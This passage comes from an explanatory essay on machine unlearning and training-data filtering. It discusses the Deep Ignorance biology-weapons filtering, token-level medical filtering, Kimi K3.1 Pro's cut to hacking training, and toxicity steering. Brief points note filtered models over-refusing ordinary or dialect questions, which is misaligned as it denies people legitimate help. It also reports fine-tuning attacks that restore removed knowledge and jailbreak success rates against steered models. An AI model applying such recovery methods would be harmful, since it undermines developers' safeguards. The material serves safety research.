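Later studies mostly agree that common unlearning methods hide knowledge rather than remove it. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) compared a model's representations of the same text before and after unlearning. The representations hardly changed in the first two thirds of the layers and diverged sharply only near the end. The study concludes that unlearning mainly affects how the model turns what it has encoded into an answer. Deleting a category's weights from the final layer of an image classifier has a similar effect.

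*De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) found that models edited with several standard methods quickly regained the facts they had unlearned when trained on those facts again. The paper's own method slowed this recovery but did not match retraining from scratch. The test used facts about fictitious people, and Deeb and Roger found that some methods look better than they are on recently taught material of this kind. Because the models were trained on the forgotten facts themselves, some of the recovery was new learning, but this is equally true of the model retrained from scratch, so the comparison is fair.

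*Rethinking Benign Relearning* shows that fine-tuning on harmless data can even bring back forgotten material by accident. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) offers the best counterexample so far. Knowledge unlearned with its method did not resurface when the models later unlearned further topics or were trained further on material they were meant to keep. This is encouraging for developers worried about ordinary updates, but it is weaker evidence that the method would withstand deliberate attempts to recover the knowledge.

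Developers also have to decide what to unlearn. In *What to Forget in Unlearning?*, Jha, Allouah and colleagues (2026) studied requests to stop a model from reproducing a song or book. The person who asks usually doesn't know which training documents contain all or part of the text. When the researchers selected the data to unlearn with knowledge of the test, the models almost completely stopped reproducing the requested text. But they also lost knowledge of material nobody had asked to remove, and some lost general ability. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, also warns that stronger suppression doesn't necessarily mean better removal.

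### How erasure compares with relabeling

Concepts erased from word embeddings, image generators and language models have often proved recoverable. The erasure methods achieve different things, so recovery doesn't mean that every method failed.

| Achievement | Typical method | What can remain |
|---|---|---|
| The model stops producing the concept | Deleting a category's output; most unlearning | The representation and most of the weights |
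| Linear probes can't read the concept | Subtracting directions; LEACE | Nonlinear traces and related features |
| The model no longer contains the information | Retraining without the material | Whatever other data teaches |

Suppressing an output may be enough if the aim is to keep users from seeing an insult. Removing a readable direction helps when a linear classifier makes the next decision, because the classifier can no longer use the concept directly. Neither is enough if someone will fine-tune the whole network, because fine-tuning can use whatever remains of the concept.

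Relabeling the data and retraining the model removes the effect of the curators' judgment but leaves groupings based on visible differences, such as worn clothes. Erasing the concept from a trained model may instead remove a visible feature that the network would have learned anyway, while leaving the old label's influence in the weights of earlier layers.

Deeb and Roger consider a fact removed if changing it would not have changed the weights after unlearning, apart from random variation in training. The same standard works for labels. Suppose a curator tosses a coin to decide whether to label a photo "failure" or "child", and a developer later removes the distinction. The label's influence is gone if nobody can tell from the final weights how the coin landed. Retraining with both categories merged into "person" always meets this standard, because the dataset is then the same whichever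 way the coin landed. Subtracting a direction from the final representation probably doesn't, since it leaves the rest of the network unchanged. A network can meet the standard and still recognize worn clothes or children.

The comparison between facts and social categories has limits, however. A date such as 1948 can be nearly independent of everything else a model knows, so removing it need not damage much. Gender is spread over many directions in word embeddings, and in pictures it is tied to clothes, hairstyles and occupations. A model that had lost every clue to gender would also have lost much of its knowledge of those things. (Some specific material is widely spread too, such as a song that many websites quote.)

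This also makes relearning tests hard to interpret for social categories. Deeb and Roger's test requires facts that don't help in guessing one another, and they acknowledge that it doesn't suit general abilities. Photos labeled "woman" do help a model recognize other women. If a model quickly relearned "failure" from a few hundred photos, the category might still have been in its weights, or the model might have used its ordinary knowledge of clothes and faces to learn the stereotype again. To tell which, researchers would need to train a model that had never trained on the category on the same photos and see whether it learned just as fast.

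## Training a model without the unwanted material

Unlearning is hard because the developer has to undo what the model has already learned. A developer who is training a new model can instead remove the unwanted material from the data first. The remaining data may still teach the concept, so researchers test filtered models in much the same way as edited ones.

### Language models without weapons biology

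In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered out biology text that might help someone make a weapon. They trained several language models from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The models had the same design, with 6.9 billion weights each, and differed in which documents the filter had removed.

Another language model listed key terms for the filter, such as "pathogen", from 24,453 documents on the unwanted topics. The strict version of the filter removed every document that contained at least two of the terms, or about 8% of the main training data. A milder version kept any of these documents that a classifier judged harmless. In the final stage of training, it removed 5% of the data, compared with 9% for the strict version. Many of the terms also appear in ordinary biology, but the filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on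 tests of general knowledge.

The standard test of this kind of biology has four options per question, and anyone who always picks the longest option gets 46% right. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a harder test in which the model had to judge each answer without seeing the others, and the filtered models did no better than guessing.

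O'Brien and colleagues also fine-tuned the filtered models on 305 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training, more than ten times as many as models edited after training could withstand. Fine-tuning on unrelated encyclopedia articles didn't increase the filtered models' knowledge of the removed topics, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a trained model's processing of unwanted text.

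Ten thousand training steps took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, so a determined person could easily continue training. O'Brien and colleagues argue that good training text is a larger obstacle than computing power. The documents and test questions they used cost more than $200,000 to produce.

The filtered models could still use the information when someone supplied it. In another test, O'Brien and colleagues asked 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and put the relevant abstract in the prompt. The unfiltered model did well, and so did the filtered models, which lacked particular facts but had learned enough biology and English to understand them as soon as they appeared in the prompt. Circuit breaking prevented the model from using the abstract, unless the researchers fine-tuned it first.

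### Removing words instead of documents

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried to remove medical knowledge from language models while keeping knowledge of biology. They compared filtering whole documents with two ways of filtering individual words, masking and removal. Masking leaves the medical words in the text but doesn't train the model to predict them. Removal replaces each medical word with a blank, so the model neither receives the word as input nor is trained to predict it.

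An unfiltered model predicted medical text as well as the largest model trained with removal, using about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. For document filtering, the figure was about one thirtieth. Models trained on filtered data scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, and one answered a question about bone cysts by calling them "a type of bacteria". The effect of filtering grew with model size, up to the largest model trained, which had 1.8 billion weights.

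They then measured how much medical text each of the largest models needed to match the unfiltered one. The table compares these amounts with the amount a model needed after unlearning.

| How the developer removed medicine | Medical text needed to relearn it |
|---|---|
| Unlearning after training | 1 |
| Filtering whole documents | 1.5 |
| Masking medical words | 3 |
| Replacing medical words with blanks | 13 |

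Document filtering did only slightly better than unlearning in Rathi and Radford's experiments, whereas O'Brien and colleagues found a more than tenfold advantage. One possible reason is that the strict filter O'Brien's group used removed every document with two listed terms, while Rathi and Radford set their classifier to balance missed documents against mistaken removals. The two groups also measured recovery differently, so the numbers aren't directly comparable.

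Rathi and Radford also looked at what the filtered models still represented. A linear probe could distinguish medical words from other words almost as well as in an unfiltered model, but probes had trouble distinguishing words in neurology papers from words in infectious disease papers. This is probably because all medical words were unfamiliar to the filtered models, which made them easy to recognize as a group but hard to tell apart. Researchers who ran only the first probe might conclude that the model still had medical knowledge, although it could barely answer a medical question.

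### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Filtering had a much smaller effect on Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in October 2026. Moonshot planned to publish the weights, and it removed material about cyberattacks from the training data to limit misuse. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on the company's own test of exploiting real software flaws, a version trained on the unfiltered data solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released version solved 81%. The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3%.

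*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes the test, in which the model receives a program's source code, a short hint and the finished program, and has three attempts to make the program run code of the model's choosing. The programs include the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. Removing the unwanted material doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%. Kimi still gained 48 percentage points over its predecessor and would have gained 57 without the removal, so the removed material would have accounted for only about a sixth of the improvement.

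Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as "a post-trained version of Kimi K3", which means that Moonshot trained the older model further. Moonshot removed the hacking material only from this later training, so K3.1 Pro kept whatever K3 had already learned about hacking. *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) reports that Moonshot also kept its general programming tasks. Attacking a program and repairing it both require finding the flaw, so training on repairs also teaches much of what an attacker needs.

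The company aimed only to avoid making the most capable freely available models even better at hacking. It reported that a rival open model from DeepSeek scored 85.7% on the same test. Removing the unwanted material therefore put Kimi below an existing competitor, but it did not make Kimi poor at hacking.

### How a filtered concept can return

Kimi's score illustrates composition, in which a model builds a missing concept from parts that the filter allowed. An image generator that has seen horses and blue cars can probably draw a blue horse. Thiel made the same point about abuse images in a report on LAION-5B. Huh and colleagues trained a network without some ImageNet categories, and it learned most of what it needed for those categories from the remaining ones.

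A model like CLIP could compose an insult in the same way. Suppose it represents the phrase "unsuccessful person" as the sum of its lists of numbers for the two words, $v_1 + v_2$. A picture with the representation $u$ then gets the score

$$u \cdot (v_1 + v_2) = u \cdot v_1 + u \cdot v_2.$$

The model can rank photographs of strangers by how "unsuccessful" they look, even if no caption in its training data contained the phrase "unsuccessful person". Captions about people and captions about unsuccessful things are enough. Real text networks combine words in more complex ways than addition, but they also handle new phrases, which is much of what makes them useful.

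A model can compose material that was filtered from its training data only if the parts it has learned determine the whole. General knowledge doesn't reveal an organization's founding date, so filtering should remove that fact fairly well. Similarly, a slur's spelling doesn't reveal which group it insults, but a model can easily express the same contempt by combining ordinary words.

A model can also infer a concept from indirect mentions. If a filter deletes every page that contains a certain slur, other pages may still report that a football player was banned for insulting his opponent's nationality, or print the word with some letters missing. Filters also miss some direct mentions, and one that catches 99% of a million leaves 10,000 in the training data.

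Rathi and Radford mention an early example. GPT-2, a language model from 2019, picked up basic French from fragments quoted in some of the English web pages it was trained on. Because the fragments were actual French, this shows how much a model can learn from small amounts of leftover text more than how well it can infer something it has never seen.

The comparison of masking with removal is better evidence. Neither model was trained to predict medical words, but the masked model still received them as input when predicting nearby ordinary words. If "catheter" often comes before "bladder" or "nurse", a model can learn something about catheters by getting better at predicting those other words. The model trained with blanks in place of the medical words didn't have this information, and later needed about four times as much medical text to catch up.

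O'Brien and colleagues saw something similar when they added false versions of the weapons documents, written by a language model, to the training data. This often raised the filtered models' test scores, although the researchers had expected the models to know even less about the subject. They suspect that the documents made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better on the test.

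A developer can reduce inference by filtering more strictly, but this also deletes more harmless text, as the C4 blocklist did. Stricter filtering for the concept itself does little against composition. To prevent composition, the developer would have to remove some of the concept's parts, which for hacking would produce a model that is bad at programming.

### Whether a model needs the concept in order to refuse it

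Some researchers think filtering can make a model less safe. A model trained without examples of abuse may not recognize it, and then the model can neither refuse to write it nor help moderators find it.

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) tested how filtering toxic text out of training data affects language models with 1.5 billion parameters in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*. They scored web pages with Perspective, a program that estimates how toxic a text is, and removed pages above various thresholds before training. They then fine-tuned each model on labeled examples of offensive text and tested whether it could identify more. The models trained on the most heavily filtered data generated the least toxic text but were the worst at identifying it. The models that identified it best, on every test, were trained on data from which the researchers had instead removed the pages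 with the lowest toxicity scores.

The strictest filter removed 39% of the data, so some of the decline may come from having less training data. But models improved when the least toxic 8% was removed, so the content of the removed pages seems to matter too. Fine-tuning on labeled examples evidently did not make up for what the filter had removed.

The loss can be small compared with the benefit. When Longpre and colleagues left all books out of a different collection, the models' ability to identify toxic text fell by 1.3%, while their tendency to write it fell by 6.2%. (Books contain a lot of profanity and sex, though the program that rates writing quality scores them highly.)

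Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, go further and argue that toxic training data can make the finished model less toxic. Their argument starts from a lack of space. A model has to represent more features than it has numbers, so the directions for different features overlap. They measure the overlap of feature $i$ by its largest cosine with any other feature,

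$$E_i = \max_{j \neq i} |v_i \cdot v_j|,$$

where each $v$ is a direction of length 1. With an overlap of 0.9, suppressing toxicity would shift some unrelated feature almost as much. In a tiny model with 12 features and only four numbers, Li and colleagues found that a rare feature overlapped more with the others, and that the overlap fell as they added examples of it.

They then trained a language model of about a billion weights on a fixed amount of C4 mixed with different amounts of text from 4chan, an online forum with a lot of abuse. Adding a quarter as much 4chan text as C4 made linear probes for toxicity only about one percentage point more accurate on average, but it increased the number of very accurate probes. This helps with steering, which shifts the most informative parts of the representation away from toxicity while the model is writing.

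The table gives toxicity scores, from 0 to 100, for text the models generated from prompts about 13 groups of people, including ethnic and sexual minorities and disabled people.

| Treatment after training | C4 only | With 10% from 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| A prompt asking for respectful text | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |
| Training to prefer better answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |

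Before treatment, the model trained with 4chan data was more toxic than the one trained without it, but it was less toxic after every treatment. The results for strong steering exaggerate this advantage, because strong steering did considerably more damage to the 4chan model's ability to predict ordinary text. Weak steering is a fairer comparison because it damaged both models about equally, and the 4chan model's toxicity score was less than half the other model's. Increasing the share of toxic data beyond 10% made the steered model more toxic again.

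Li and colleagues also attacked the models with prompts designed to get around their safeguards. With strong steering, the attack worked on 46% of 200 harmful requests for the C4 model and 38.5% for the other model. The difference of 15 requests may be due to chance.

Their approach suits a company that runs its own model and can keep the steering on. If the company publishes the weights, anyone can switch the steering off, which leaves them with the more toxic of the two models. O'Brien and colleagues were mainly concerned with published weights, which partly explains why they favor filtering.

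They also suggest why filtering works for biology but less well for toxicity. They distinguish knowledge, which depends on precise facts in a few documents, from propensities, such as a tendency to insult people or go along with harmful requests. A propensity doesn't require any particular fact. In support, they examined models that another group had trained on data filtered for harmful content, and found that these models were not consistently harder to fine-tune into misbehaving than models trained on unfiltered data.

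Rathi and Radford show that a model doesn't always need to know a subject to refuse questions about it. They trained models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The model trained with blanks refused new medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary questions. The model trained on filtered documents refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

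They say word removal works because a model can refuse medical questions just by detecting words that were missing from its training data. This wouldn't work for toxicity, because people can write toxic sentences entirely in ordinary words. The argument that a model needs the concept of what it should refuse is therefore wrong for a subject with its own vocabulary, but probably right for toxicity.

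### Slurs and other contested categories

A developer may want a model to know that a slur exists and whom it insults, but not to use it to classify people. Knowing the slur is knowledge in O'Brien and colleagues' sense, while classifying people with it is closer to a propensity. If their distinction holds, removing every text that contains the slur would mostly remove the useful knowledge. The model might no longer recognize the insult, yet it could still associate the people it targets with crime or failure, because it can learn those associations from polite text. This remains a prediction, because their experiments concerned biology.

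The resistance to further training probably wouldn't carry over from filtering weapons text to filtering slurs. It depends partly on how hard it is to obtain good text about weapons, whereas anyone can collect slurs from a forum for free. A filtered model would also learn what a slur means from a single dictionary entry in the prompt.

When a filter has removed slurs from the training data, a model that refuses requests because their words are unfamiliar could do harm. Such a filter also deletes much ordinary writing by and about the people the slurs target, as Dodge and colleagues found with African American English. A model trained on what remains might treat the whole dialect as unfamiliar and refuse to answer harmless questions in it. It might also be unable to tell a slur from the same word used by people who have reclaimed it, as Rathi and Radford's models had trouble telling branches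 of medicine apart.

Longpre and colleagues' finding applies more directly, since their tests included hate speech and social stereotypes. It is good evidence that filtering makes models worse at recognizing abuse of particular groups. Li and colleagues' experiment also concerned such groups, but they measured only how toxic the models' text was. A model could get a low toxicity score by avoiding any mention of gay people, or by writing politely about a job applicant while still ranking him lower because of his name. To find out whether steering changes how a model classifies people, researchers would need association tests or comparisons of its decisions about otherwise identical people.

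Developers can also mark offensive text instead of deleting it, as lexicographers do with offensive words. Li and colleagues tested two earlier methods that add a note to each training text, either a toxicity score or a sentence saying whether the post is toxic. Unlike an image classifier, a language model processes these notes as part of the text and can learn from them. After training, the developer uses the same format to ask the model for non-toxic text. On prompts about groups of people, this reduced toxicity from 41.4 to 22.0 with scores and 19.0 with sentences. On a second set of prompts, chosen because they tend to provoke toxic replies, toxicity fell only slightly, from 31.2 to 28.3 with scores and 30.1 with sentences.

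Masking might suit slurs even better. The model would read a slur in context and could learn that people take offense at it, but it would not be trained to produce the word. The indirect learning that makes masking weaker against medical knowledge would be an advantage here. Rathi and Radford tested masking only on medicine, so their results don't show whether it would also keep a model from applying the slur's stereotype to people.

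The choice is simpler for an ordinary image classifier, since deleting a category named after a slur removes nothing useful. With CLIP, the developer has to check how each caption uses the word. A caption that applies a slur to the person in the photo trains the model to do the same, but one that describes a protest against the slur may help it recognize abuse. A filter that searches only for the word would delete both captions.
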